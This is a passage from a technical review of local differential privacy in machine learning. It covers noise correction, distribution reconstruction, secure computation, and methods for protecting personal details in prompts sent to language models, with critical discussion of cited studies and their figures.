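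A comparison of algorithms must also add the noise at the same point for each one, whether it affects training, queries or both. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026), a study of industrial sensors, adds equally strong noise to the training and test data for several classifiers, and notes that other arrangements are just as plausible. The same design would work for a privacy study, but this paper's results reveal little about privacy because even its strongest noise is about 400 times weaker than Laplace noise at ε = 1.

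Choosing an algorithm's settings also uses private data. If researchers try ten settings and report the best, the ten trials reveal more than a single run would. Alrawajfeh and colleagues therefore used part of the privacy budget for logistic regression and the neural network to choose a learning rate, while PrivTab needed no such tuning. This compares complete systems fairly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning algorithms, and the noise also entered PrivTab at a different point. In the main test, the researchers rescaled the data for all three without counting that step against the privacy budget. A real service would have to count it.

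Comparing algorithms also requires each one's result without noise and a suitable chance level. On a diabetes dataset, Qin and Bai compared ordinary classifiers with a histogram method, which divides the range of each feature into four parts and predicts the more common label in each resulting cell. At ε = 5, the histogram method had an error rate of 49.6%, compared with 34.3% for a classifier trained on everyone's noisy records. The classifier's error rate was the same at ε = 10, which suggests that it predicted the more common outcome for everyone. If so, neither method had learned anything useful, and the 15-point gap reflects only their different ways of guessing.

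At ε = 1000 the two methods did differ, with error rates of 39.8% for the histogram method and 22.1% for the other. Qin and Bai suggest that noise is the likely reason, since the histogram method's noise doubles with each additional feature. But with eight features the histogram has 65,536 cells, and the training set had only 2,214 people, so at least 96% of the cells would have been empty before any noise was added. The method might therefore have done badly on clean data too.

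## Recovering accuracy without lowering the privacy level

Once a phone has distorted a record and sent it, the service can process that record in any way without weakening its differential-privacy guarantee, as long as the service doesn't use the person's true data again. This property is called immunity to post-processing. Ha and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows exactly how the noise was generated. A service can therefore publish the noise distribution and correct for it.

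Services can often improve accuracy at the same privacy level, because many use noisy records inefficiently or add noise where it reduces accuracy most. Corrections can't restore information that the noise has destroyed, though, and the limits on effective sample size apply to every method.

### Reconstructing the original distribution

A service may need to know how a feature is distributed without needing anybody's exact value. Agrawal and Srikant (2000), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, showed how to estimate the original distribution from noisy records:

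1. Divide the range of values into intervals and assume that the true values are spread evenly over them.
2. For each noisy record, use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the true value is to lie in each interval, given the noise distribution and the current assumption.
3. Average these probabilities over all the records. The result becomes the new assumption.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result hardly changes.

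For example, suppose people answer a yes-or-no question using randomised response at ε = 1, and 40% of the reports are "yes". If the service starts by assuming that half the true answers are "yes", the probability that the true answer is "yes" is 73% for a "yes" report and 27% for a "no" report. Averaging these probabilities over all the reports gives a new estimate that 45% of the true answers are "yes". Repeating the calculation with 45% as the starting assumption gives 42%, and the estimate eventually settles at 28%, the same as the simple correction formula for randomised response gives.

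Agrawal and Srikant tested the procedure on two artificial distributions, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to values on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The procedure recovered the shapes of the original distributions from noisy data that looked nothing like them. The Gaussian noise was mild compared with Laplace noise at ε = 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.41 on that scale. The procedure worked about as well with uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5, which doesn't satisfy differential privacy at any finite ε. A reported value of 1.4, for example, means that the true value is at least 0.9.

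"Privacy-Preserving Data Mining" (Agrawal and Srikant, 2000) estimates the original distribution of each feature from the distorted data, then uses these estimates to choose the tests in a decision tree. It reports accuracy comparable to that of trees trained on the original data. However, the procedure reconstructs one feature at a time, so it doesn't recover the relationships between features.

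Researchers now call a close relative of this procedure the iterative Bayesian update. *On the Consistency and Performance of the Iterative Bayesian Update* (ElSalamouny and Palamidessi, 2025) compares it with matrix inversion, which solves a set of equations for the true shares and then adjusts any impossible results, such as negative shares. The two methods were about equally accurate with randomised response, but the iterative method was far more accurate with noise that favours values near the true one, for example in estimating the age distribution in the Adult census data. That noise satisfied metric privacy, a weaker guarantee that lets an observer tell distant values apart more easily than similar ones.

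ElSalamouny and Palamidessi also corrected an earlier claim that the iterative estimate always converges to the true distribution as records accumulate. It converges only if different original distributions always produce different noisy ones and some technical conditions hold. For instance, if phones round ages to the nearest decade before adding noise, no amount of data is enough to work out how many people are 31 and how many are 33.

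### Repairing a biased slope

Noise in an input shrinks the learned slope because it inflates the input's variance. A service that knows the noise variance σ² can subtract it:

corrected slope = covariance / (variance of the noisy input − σ²)

In the earlier example, noise with a variance of 1 reduced the estimated slope from its true value of 2 to 1. The covariance and the noisy input's variance were both 2. Subtracting the noise variance from the input's variance gives a corrected slope of 2/(2 − 1) = 2, the true value.

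This correction can be unstable when the noise is strong. For a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true variance is 0.083, and Laplace noise at ε = 1 adds 2. With 1,000 records, the measured variance is typically off by about 0.14, which is more than the true variance. The corrected variance would be negative roughly a quarter of the time, which would reverse the sign of the slope. With 100,000 records, the typical error is 0.014, or 17% of the true variance.

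*Tweedie Calculus* (Torres, 2026) derives corrections for more complicated models. To estimate the average of a function m(x) from values y, which are x plus Laplace noise of scale b, the service averages m(y) − b²·m″(y), where m″ is the second derivative. For x², this gives y² − 2b², which subtracts the noise variance as the slope correction does.

Torres tested a similar correction for a different kind of noise on 232,212 census blocks in the 62 counties of New York State. The input was the number of housing units in each block, which the Census Bureau publishes without noise. Torres generated artificial outcomes that depended on this number with a slope of 0.20, then added noise to the inputs 1,000 times. The noise had a standard deviation of about 15 units, while the median block had 16. Each model's slope was compared with the slope from the noise-free inputs:

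| Median over the 62 counties | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bias | 0.0379 | 0.0001 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.0384 | 0.0062 |

The variance rose in all 62 counties, but the reduction in bias outweighed this increase in 58 and the difference was negligible in the other four. The conditions were much easier than under local differential privacy, because the Census Bureau holds the true data and adds noise only to counts. The noise was between 0.05 and 1.42 times as large as the normal variation between blocks, whereas Laplace noise at ε = 1 is 4.9 times as large as the normal variation in an evenly spread feature.

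The correction also depends on the exact shape of the noise. In a related model, Torres replaced the true noise distribution, which produces only whole numbers, with a normal distribution of the same variance. This substantially distorted the corrected estimates.

Agarwal and Singh (2021), in *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data*, present a method that doesn't require knowledge of the noise distribution. It relies on columns that nearly repeat each other, such as an area's disability, medical and unemployment benefits. The method keeps the patterns that many columns share and discards the rest, which is mostly noise. Agarwal and Singh added noise to the data from a well-known study of import competition and US jobs, at the level planned for the 2020 census, and recovered the study's main results without losing statistical precision.

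That noise protected data about whole areas. If individuals had to split a fixed privacy budget ε across nearly identical features, they would add more noise than averaging could remove. The same happens when a person splits the budget across repeated reports of a single value.

As noted earlier, correcting a slope can make predictions worse if users' queries are as noisy as the training data.

### Asking users whether a model works

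A service with only noisy records can't easily tell which of its models are any good. Qin and Bai solve this by having some users test the models on their own true data. In their simulations with 3,000 users, the method works as follows:

1. 500 users send noisy records. The service draws 50 random sets of 50 records and trains a model on each set.
2. The other 2,500 users send no records. The service divides them into 50 groups and gives each group one model.
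3. Each of these users runs the model on their true record and checks whether the answer is right. They report "right" or "wrong" using randomised response, so at ε = 1 the report is true 73% of the time.
4. The service corrects the share of "right" reports for the randomisation to estimate each model's accuracy.
5. If the estimate is below 50%, the service reverses the model's answers. A model that is right 40% of the time becomes one that is right 60% of the time.
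6. The service combines the models in a weighted average. Each weight is proportional to how far the estimated accuracy exceeds a cutoff, and models below the cutoff get no weight. With a cutoff of 70%, a model at 80% counts twice as much as one at 75%.

The feedback is efficient because each user uses the whole ε for a single yes-or-no answer instead of splitting it over several features and a label. It is still imprecise for a single model, since with 50 users at ε = 1, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is about 15 percentage points.

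Qin and Bai tested the method on data about diabetes and about employees leaving a company. The table compares its error rates, in percent, with those of a single model trained on noisy records from everybody:

| ε | Diabetes, single model | Diabetes, new method | Employees, single model | Employees, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8 | 43.4 | 48.3 | 44.2 |
| 0.5 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.6 | 34.4 |
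| 1 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 39.1 | 34.4 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| 1000 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 29.5 | 29.7 |

Most of the gain at ε = 1 comes from reversal. On the diabetes data, reversal lowered the small models' average error rate from 48.5% to 34.9%, and averaging the models lowered the error rate only slightly further.

These gains are less impressive than they look. The error rates level off at almost exactly 34.3% and 34.4%, which suggests that the models predict the more common outcome for everyone (as noted earlier for the diabetes data). If so, the method mainly identified which outcome was more common. The service could have done that more easily by using randomised response to ask all 2,214 people in the diabetes training data for their outcome. It would then have identified the more common outcome almost every time at ε = 0.5, and often enough at ε = 0.1 to give an average error rate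 of about 41.5%, slightly better than the new method's.

The simulations are stronger evidence because both outcomes were about equally common. Reversal and averaging also substantially lowered the error rates in the simulations when ε was small. However, reversal works only with two classes, so a service that recognises six activities couldn't use it directly.

### Shaping the noise

Noise in some directions hardly affects a prediction. If a model depends only on the sum of two features, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. Ha and colleagues use this fact to move noise out of the directions that matter:

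1. Before anyone sends data, the service takes a public model and public records and calculates how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in each direction.
2. The phone stretches the user's record along the important directions and shrinks it along the others.
3. It clips the result to a fixed size and adds ordinary noise.
4. It then undoes the stretching, which reduces the noise in the important directions and increases it in the rest.

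Clipping is essential. Stretching alone would widen the range of possible records and require more noise, which would cancel the benefit.

Ha and colleagues tested the method with Laplace noise and with PrivUnit2, which randomises the direction of the whole record instead of adding noise to each value. The first four rows show the root-mean-square error in predicting household electricity use, and the last four show the accuracy of sorting photographs into ten classes:

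| Task and noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Laplace | 17.63 | 8.82 | 4.41 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| Electricity, shaped Laplace | 1.05 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Electricity, PrivUnit2 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Electricity, shaped PrivUnit2 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Photographs, Laplace | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 12.5% |
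| Photographs, shaped Laplace | 10.5% | 11.0% | 12.2% | 16.1% | 24.2% |
| Photographs, PrivUnit2 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 14.3% | 22.3% | 36.2% |
| Photographs, shaped PrivUnit2 | 11.9% | 14.1% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 58.4% |

Without noise, the electricity error was 0.07 and the accuracy on photographs was 83.7%. At ε = 1, shaping the Laplace noise reduced the electricity error about sixteenfold. But predicting roughly the average for every household would probably give an error of about 0.19, and shaped Laplace noise has a lower error than that only when ε is about 4 or higher.

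Accuracy depends heavily on which directions are chosen. When Ha and colleagues chose them by how much the data vary along them, instead of how strongly the model responds to them, accuracy on the photographs fell to about 10%, the chance level, even at ε = 10.

Shaping leaves the privacy guarantee unchanged. Clipping brings every possible record within the same fixed limits, and the noise ensures that any two records within those limits produce a given output with probabilities that differ by at most a factor of e^ε. Undoing the stretching afterwards is post-processing, which can't weaken the guarantee. The proof requires the service to fix the directions, the amount of stretching and the clipping limit in advance, using only public information. If it tuned them on users' private records, the settings could leak data.

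The method needs a public model, which also limits its usefulness. If the model is small enough to run on the phone, users can make the prediction there without sending any data.

### Mixing records before adding noise

For linear regression, a data holder can hide individual records by mixing them. In *Privacy-Utility Trade-off of Linear Regression under Random Projections and Additive Noise*, Showkatbakhsh, Karakus and Diggavi (2019) compared this method, called random projection, with adding Gaussian noise directly. Random projection replaces the records with a smaller number of mixtures, each a randomly weighted sum of all the records. The holder mixes the outcomes with the same weights and adds noise only if the mixing doesn't hide the features well enough.

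They measure privacy in bits of information about a single number in the data. If every feature lies between −1 and 1 and b is the permitted number of bits, the required noise variances are:

- Direct noise: 1/(2^(2b) − 1)
- Noise after mixing: k/(2^(2b) − 1) − f², or zero if this is negative

Here f² is roughly the smallest sum of squared values for any one feature. Suppose 10,000 records have features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so f² is about 3,300. At half a bit, direct noise must have a variance of 1, three times that of the features, which shrinks the learned slopes to about a quarter of their true values. With up to about 3,300 mixtures, the holder doesn't need to add any noise.

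The paper also gives an upper bound on each method's error, expressed as a ratio to the lowest possible error on the original data. As the number of records grows, the bound for direct noise typically approaches a constant above 1, because attenuation remains. When mixing needs no noise, its bound is (1 + t)², where t can shrink in proportion to √(d/k) for d features and k mixtures. Its relative error therefore approaches 1 if k keeps growing but grows more slowly than the number of records.

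Upper bounds alone don't prove that one method is better. The bound for direct noise holds only when the noise is fairly weak, so it doesn't cover the paper's simulations at half a bit. In those simulations, mixing still had a lower error than direct noise for every number of records tested. The best number of mixtures was smaller under strict privacy than under looser privacy. On handwritten 4s and 9s, the smallest number of mixtures also gave the lowest error.

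The comparison favours mixing in one respect, because Showkatbakhsh and colleagues didn't correct the slopes learned from directly noised data. Subtracting the known noise variance would have removed much of the bias in those slopes.

Mixing also gives weaker protection than most methods discussed so far. Somebody must hold everyone's true data to mix them, and the guarantee covers a single number rather than a person's whole record. Even for that number, the paper's conversion of half a bit to differential privacy gives a δ above 0.5, far too large to be useful. The required noise also depends on the true data, so the holder can't safely publish the noise's variance.

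### More records and public data

Extra records, preferably from new people, reduce random error but not bias, so they may help little if the learning method leaves a bias. In one of Qin and Bai's simulations, increasing the training set for each model from 50 to 500 noisy records had little effect when ε was small. Using data from extra users to test the models improved accuracy more.

Before collecting any private data, a service can use public data to choose which features to collect, set the range of each feature, or train a model that condenses a long record into a few numbers. Ha and colleagues, for example, used public photographs to train a network that reduces each image from 3,072 colour values to 64 features, which leaves far fewer numbers that need noise. Qin and Bai cite a locally private decision tree from 2024 that uses public data to learn at the best possible rate.

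Such experiments often make public data look more useful than they would be in practice, because the "public" and "private" records come from the same collection. Ha and colleagues made the photograph test somewhat harder by brightening the private images. But a service for people with an unusual disease may find no similar public records. If it pays volunteers for undistorted data, those volunteers lose the protection that everyone else gets.

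### Encrypted computation and secure hardware

Encryption can protect a query without distorting it. With homomorphic encryption, the phone encrypts the 43 numbers that describe a window, and the server applies its model to them without being able to read them. Only the phone can decrypt the prediction. Accuracy stays close to that of the original model, although many schemes must replace some calculations with simpler approximations.

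The drawback of cryptographic methods is their computational overhead, which Qin and Bai describe as typically high. The overhead depends heavily on the model. Each successive multiplication of encrypted numbers adds computation, so a linear model requires much less than a deep neural network.

Encrypted data also take up more space. In CKKS, a widely used scheme for approximate arithmetic, a typical encrypted message consists of two lists of 8,192 numbers of up to 218 bits each, or about 450 kilobytes, compared with 344 bytes for the 43 original numbers. A phone that encrypts a window every ten seconds would send about 160 megabytes an hour instead of about 0.12. One message can hold around 95 windows, but waiting to fill it would delay predictions by 16 minutes.

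Secure hardware usually requires much less computation. The phone sends an encrypted query to an isolated part of the server's processor, which decrypts it, runs the model on ordinary numbers and encrypts the answer. The model needs no approximations, and the isolation is meant to stop even the server's operator from seeing the data. But users must trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from this hardware by measuring side effects such as timing and memory use.

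Neither method hides when a user sends queries or protects a prediction that the service later sees. In the activity-recognition design described at the start, for example, the server stores every prediction. The two methods also don't limit what a trained model or published statistics reveal about the people in the training data, so a service still needs to add noise to limit that.

However, encryption can reduce the amount of noise needed for training. In secure aggregation, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives only masked values, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. Each phone can then add a small share of the noise, just enough for the total to be private. In the earlier example of an average over 10,000 people, this makes the error from noise 100 times smaller, as small as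 with a trusted data holder. If some phones drop out or leave out their share, the total contains too little noise, so the others must add somewhat more to allow for this.

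## Distorting prompts sent to language models

The queries discussed so far have been short lists of numbers, but a query to a chatbot is a prompt, which is free text that can be anything from one question to a whole medical file. Users often include personal details on purpose, because information about their situation improves the answer.

Text is harder to distort than numbers. A phone sensor reading has a range, which determines how much noise it needs, and a slightly wrong reading often leaves the prediction unchanged. Words have no such range, and no word lies halfway between "aspirin" and "insulin". A model that receives one instead of the other gives advice about the wrong drug. Removing "not" from "I am not pregnant" reverses its meaning and changes the task.

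Randomised response doesn't need a range, but it works even worse with a whole vocabulary than with Apple's emojis. With 50,000 possible words, a phone at ε = 1 would keep the true word about once in 18,000. Keeping it half the time requires an ε of 10.8 per word, or about 1,080 for a 100-word prompt.

A strict guarantee for whole prompts would also prevent useful answers. At a small ε, a question about a rash would have to look much like a question about a tax return once distorted, so the model couldn't distinguish them.

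### Randomising words

Embeddings make it possible to distort a word by a small or large amount. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. In a method that Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues published in 2020, the phone adds noise to a word's embedding and sends the real word whose embedding is nearest to the result. "Diabetes" might become "asthma" with a little noise and "harvest" with a lot. The privacy guarantee covers one word at a time and is only metric privacy, which gives weaker protection against telling two words apart when their meanings are less similar.

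A method called CusText gives each word a short list of possible replacements and picks one at random. With 20 words on the list and ordinary randomised response, a phone would keep the true word 13% of the time at ε = 1, 51% at ε = 3 and 89% at ε = 5. But the guarantee hides a word only among the others on its list. If every word on the list is an illness, the provider still learns that the user asked about an illness.

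In private paraphrasing, a small language model on the user's device rewrites the prompt. To choose each word, the model scores every word in its vocabulary and picks one at random, favoring high scores. A method called DP-Prompt clips the scores to a range of fixed width Δ and divides them by a temperature T. A higher temperature makes the words' chances of being picked more equal. Each word then uses at most 2Δ/T of the privacy budget, and a text of n words uses at most 2nΔ/T.

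This guarantee can cover the whole prompt, but only if ε is the total for all the words the model writes. Suppose the scores have a range of 10 and the paraphrase has 100 words. A total ε of 100 then requires a temperature of 20, at which the best next word is only 1.65 times as likely as the worst. The paraphrase is then close to a random string of words, yet an ε of 100 is still very weak protection.

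Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SharedRequest*, compared several of these methods on multiple-choice questions about business, which OpenAI's GPT-4o answered. Without protection its F1 score was 0.899, and guessing among four options would give about 0.25. RanText, in the first row, is another replacement method, which draws its lists at random:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
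| RanText | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.435 |
| CusText | 0.473 | 0.603 | 0.649 |
| Private paraphrasing | 0.496 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

At ε = 1, these methods preserve between a fifth and two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, found a much larger loss of accuracy from private paraphrasing. On medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 9.8% at ε = 100. That is worse than guessing, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two studies. The studies may have counted ε differently or distorted different amounts of text.

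Mai and colleagues propose hiding the unaltered prompt among decoys. An intermediary collects prompts that share an instruction, such as "suggest a career for someone who works in", adds decoys with other plausible details, and sends the shuffled batch to the provider. Users encrypt their private details so that only the provider can read them, and the provider doesn't learn which user sent which prompt. Because every user gets an answer to the true prompt, GPT-4o's score of 0.900 was practically the same as without protection. The score was 0.848 when users first simplified their prompts to save costs.

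The method fails if the intermediary and the provider share what they know, or if the decoys look implausible. Classifiers trained to spot the genuine prompts scored around 80% against randomly chosen decoys. After the intermediary filtered out implausible combinations, the classifiers scored at most about 63%.

### Randomising characters

*Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, March 2026) applies randomised response to single characters. The phone keeps each character or replaces it with one of the 93 other printable ones. It leaves spaces unchanged, so the length of each word remains visible. The remote model then repairs the text as far as possible before carrying out the task.

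The idea behind distorting characters in a prompt is that a language model can repair ordinary words but not personal ones. Most readers can work out that "Pje2$e c4pq a d&ctBr" means "Please call a doctor". But if the name "Chervy" is distorted to "Ch%r$y", it could equally be "Cherry" or "Charly", and the rest of the sentence seldom shows which name is right.

The researchers tested this on 1,304 medical records and on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The records contained an average of 22 personal details each and the emails 8. Two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, repaired and summarised the distorted texts. The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini recovered exactly in the medical records. The last column, calculated from the method's formula, gives the chance that a random string of six characters arrives intact:

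| ε per character | Characters kept | Ordinary words recovered | Personal words recovered | Random string intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 4.7% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 61% | 42.9% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 5.5 | 72% | 70.0% | 17.9% | 14.5% |
| 6 | 81% | 83.1% | 33.9% | 28.8% |
| 6.5 | 88% | 89.2% | 64.0% | 45.6% |

Up to about ε = 6, the model recovered personal words only slightly more often than expected by chance, but at ε = 6.5 it clearly did better. Asking it to repair the text a second time raised the recovery of personal words at ε = 5.5 only slightly, from 17.9% to 19.3%. Full names were harder to recover than single names, and streets were harder than cities.

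Batan Arachchige and colleagues found no consistent link between a word's frequency and whether it was recovered, although they had expected rare words to be the hardest. Context seems to matter more, because it narrows down the possibilities for an ordinary word far more than for a name.

The recommended ε is 5.5 for GPT-4o mini and 6 for Llama. With GPT-4o mini at that setting, summaries of the repaired texts were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The similarity score compares the general meaning of two texts, so it could stay high when an important detail is wrong. At ε = 5.5, a two-digit dose in a medical record reaches the model unchanged only about half the time, and the surrounding text may not reveal the right number.

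The formal guarantee at these settings is very weak. It covers one character, so a six-character word has an ε of 33. On average, more than four of the six characters arrive unchanged, which would often be enough to pick a name from a list of a hospital's patients. The researchers acknowledge that such a list would help an attacker, but they tested only what a model could recover from the text itself.

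They also compared their method with Feyisetan's noisy embeddings and with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects and removes personal details. An ε for a character is not comparable to an ε for a word, and Presidio has no ε, so they measured privacy as the share of personal words that the model failed to recover. At similar levels of privacy, character noise preserved the summaries better than word noise, because a word with a wrong character gives more clues to the original than a replacement word does. Presidio also preserved the summaries well, because it leaves most of the text unchanged. However, it offers only one level of protection and can miss unusual identifiers, such as a hospital's internal record number.

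### Removing or replacing personal details

Tools that people can actually use tend to work more like Presidio. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts and found none that used differential privacy. Some remove personal details, while others run the model locally or on secure hardware. Removal has no formal guarantee, unlike the randomised methods:

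| Method | Formal guarantee | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy embeddings | Metric privacy | One word |
| Replacement from a short list | ε, among the words on the list | One word |
| Character noise | ε-local differential privacy | One character |
| Private paraphrasing | ε-local differential privacy | The whole prompt, if ε counts every word written |
| Decoys | A relaxed form of differential privacy | The private details in one prompt, among listed alternatives |
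| Removing or replacing details | None | – |

How much removing sensitive statements from a prompt harms the answer depends on the task. Liu, Xie and colleagues measured this in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* in September 2026, using 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. They removed one statement at a time and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, answer the original and the edited prompt. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, scored both answers.

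Removing social details, such as family relationships, from prompts that asked the model to do a specific job lowered the score by 14.25 points, the largest reported loss. Removing health details from the same kind of prompt raised the score by 0.19 points, apparently because those details had only interfered with the model's work. Removing them from conversations where users wanted personal support lowered it by 5.78 points.

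Liu and colleagues also tried replacing details with invented ones. For health details in prompts that set a specific task, replacement scored 14.04 points lower than removal and about 13.85 points lower than the original prompt. If a user with asthma asks for a training plan and the prompt says "diabetes" instead, the model builds the plan around the wrong illness. If the prompt mentions no illness, the plan is more general but not misleading. The model can also respond to a gap by requesting the missing detail, but it has no way to detect an invented one.

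Replacing details did slightly better than removing them where the answer depended less on the exact fact. In personal support, replacing health details scored 1.64 points better than removing them, since a model can respond sympathetically to any illness. When users wanted help with a financial problem, an invented sum scored 1.33 points better than no sum, because the model could still show the calculation.

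Unlike accuracy, a reward score has no fixed maximum or chance level, so a drop of 14.25 points doesn't mean that 14.25% more answers were wrong. A reward model may also score a fluent answer higher than a correct one. The individual figures are uncertain too, because some combinations of task and detail were probably rare. If the 384 prompts had the same mix as the researchers' full collection of 9,757, only about 20 social details and 10 health details came from prompts that set a specific job.

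Details also interact. Removing a health condition and a related interest together lowered the score by 6.05 points more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, probably because each helped to explain the other. Other details overlap. If someone says they are a student and also mentions studying, removing only one of these details protects little privacy, because the other reveals it.

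A phone can keep the original details and put them back into the answer. Liu and colleagues built a small model, Veilmind-4B, that runs on the user's device and decides for each detail whether to keep, remove or replace it. After the remote model answers, Veilmind-4B adds the missing details. In a test with 200 prompts, another model judged which answers were at least as good as those to the original prompts:

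| Setting | Answers at least as good | Sensitive statements still sent |
|---|---|---|
| Priority to privacy | 66.0% | 40.5% |
| Priority to answer quality | 87.0% | 72.8% |

Even when privacy took priority, two fifths of the sensitive statements reached the provider. Restoring the details raised the share of good answers by 7 percentage points.

Restoring a name works when the name doesn't affect the answer, but it can't supply reasoning that the remote model never did. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Veilmind-4B changes this to a question about travel from "a city in the Balkans to a city in Italy", and the remote model suggests a ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The restored answer describes a trip by car across the Strait of Otranto, well south of that ferry route, but the judging model gave it full marks.

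*LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (Mao and Zhao, 2026) replaces the entire topic of a text while keeping its sentence structure. "The thief robs the bank" might become "the waiter wipes the table". The remote model can still identify who did what, and a dictionary on the user's device translates its answer back. On questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage, accuracy was 93.0%, close to the result without protection. Averaged over four sets of questions, 3.1% of sensitive phrases remained in the text, compared with 63.1% under a method that replaces only sensitive names and terms.

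The loss was larger when the model had to write its own text. When asked to write sentences using given concepts, it included 89% of the concepts with protection and 93% without, and protection made its sentences overlap much less with the reference answers. The method also can't work when the answer depends on the content it replaces. For example, a model can't recommend a treatment for asthma if distortion has changed the subject of the prompt from asthma to something unrelated.

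### Inferring hidden details from context

Removing a detail doesn't help much if a capable model can infer it from the rest of the prompt. Loiseau and colleagues give the example of an online comment about cheap shopping and cooking ahead for "busy uni days". An attacking model inferred from this phrase that the writer had been to university. It still guessed correctly when one anonymising model changed the phrase to "school days" and another changed it to "academic days", and only the replacement "weekdays" hid the writer's education.

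In *PromptGraph*, Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often such inference succeeds. When a simple program masked recognisable patterns, such as email addresses, an attacker recovered the exact hidden value in about 9% of cases but inferred the kind of sensitive information or its meaning in 70%. Counting only exact matches would therefore make masking look much safer than it is. The character-level results have the same problem, because they count only exact recovery of personal words.

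The researchers' own method also hides harmless-looking phrases that give private information away, unless too much of the remaining text depends on them. It reduced exact recovery of private information to about 5% and inference of it to about 35%. When they switched off the part that looks for contextual clues, inference rose from 35% to 56%, but the quality of the model's computer code also rose, from 0.54 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the clues help both the attacker and the model writing the code.

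Gu and colleagues report that their method has the best balance of privacy and quality, but models using it still got most medical exam questions wrong. Accuracy was 25% with Llama 3.1 8B, about what guessing among four options would give, and 34% with the best of the three models they tested.

Ganesh and colleagues argue that no single rule can suit every prompt, so protection should depend on the task. Someone planning a marathon may only want to avoid targeted advertising and can tolerate a rough answer, while an employee who summarises confidential reports needs strong protection and an accurate summary. More than three quarters of the 31 research papers they reviewed, and all 11 tools, offered protection for every use of a language model. They instead recommend separate systems for particular applications, and tests that reflect how people will use them.

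Loiseau and colleagues offer some evidence for this approach. Their program tries out many instructions for an anonymising model, scores the results on examples from one task, and keeps the instructions that best balance privacy and usefulness there. Seven of the researchers' colleagues then rated 100 biographies and prompts without knowing which method had produced each version:

| Method | Private enough | Still useful |
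|---|---|---|
| Masking personal details | 52% | 87% |
| Private paraphrasing | 90% | 8% |
| Instructions tuned to the task | 89% | 85% |

Tuning doesn't remove the trade-off on harder tasks. On the medical exam questions, accuracy was 45.9% with tuned instructions, a loss of 28%. Masking personal details gave 59.5%, a loss of 7%, which could be due to chance with only 125 questions. However, masking left the writing style almost unchanged, and the privacy test for these questions measured style.

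Adapting protection to the task also depends on a program that detects sensitive information. Veilmind-4B detected 73% of the sensitive statements in its test, and it can't protect those it misses.

The measurements give little evidence of how well distortion protects prompts from the strongest models of 2026. Mao and Zhao used GPT-4 as an attacker, Loiseau and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Mai and colleagues used GPT-5.2, the newest of the three. At ε = 1, GPT-5.2 inferred private details about as often when decoys hid them as after private paraphrasing. More capable models have appeared since, and they can probably infer more from the same text. A provider can also store a prompt and analyse it years later with a better model.

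Batan Arachchige and colleagues therefore advise choosing ε by testing against the strongest available model. A differential-privacy guarantee holds against any future model, but at the values of ε that keep a prompt useful, it allows so much leakage that it offers little protection.
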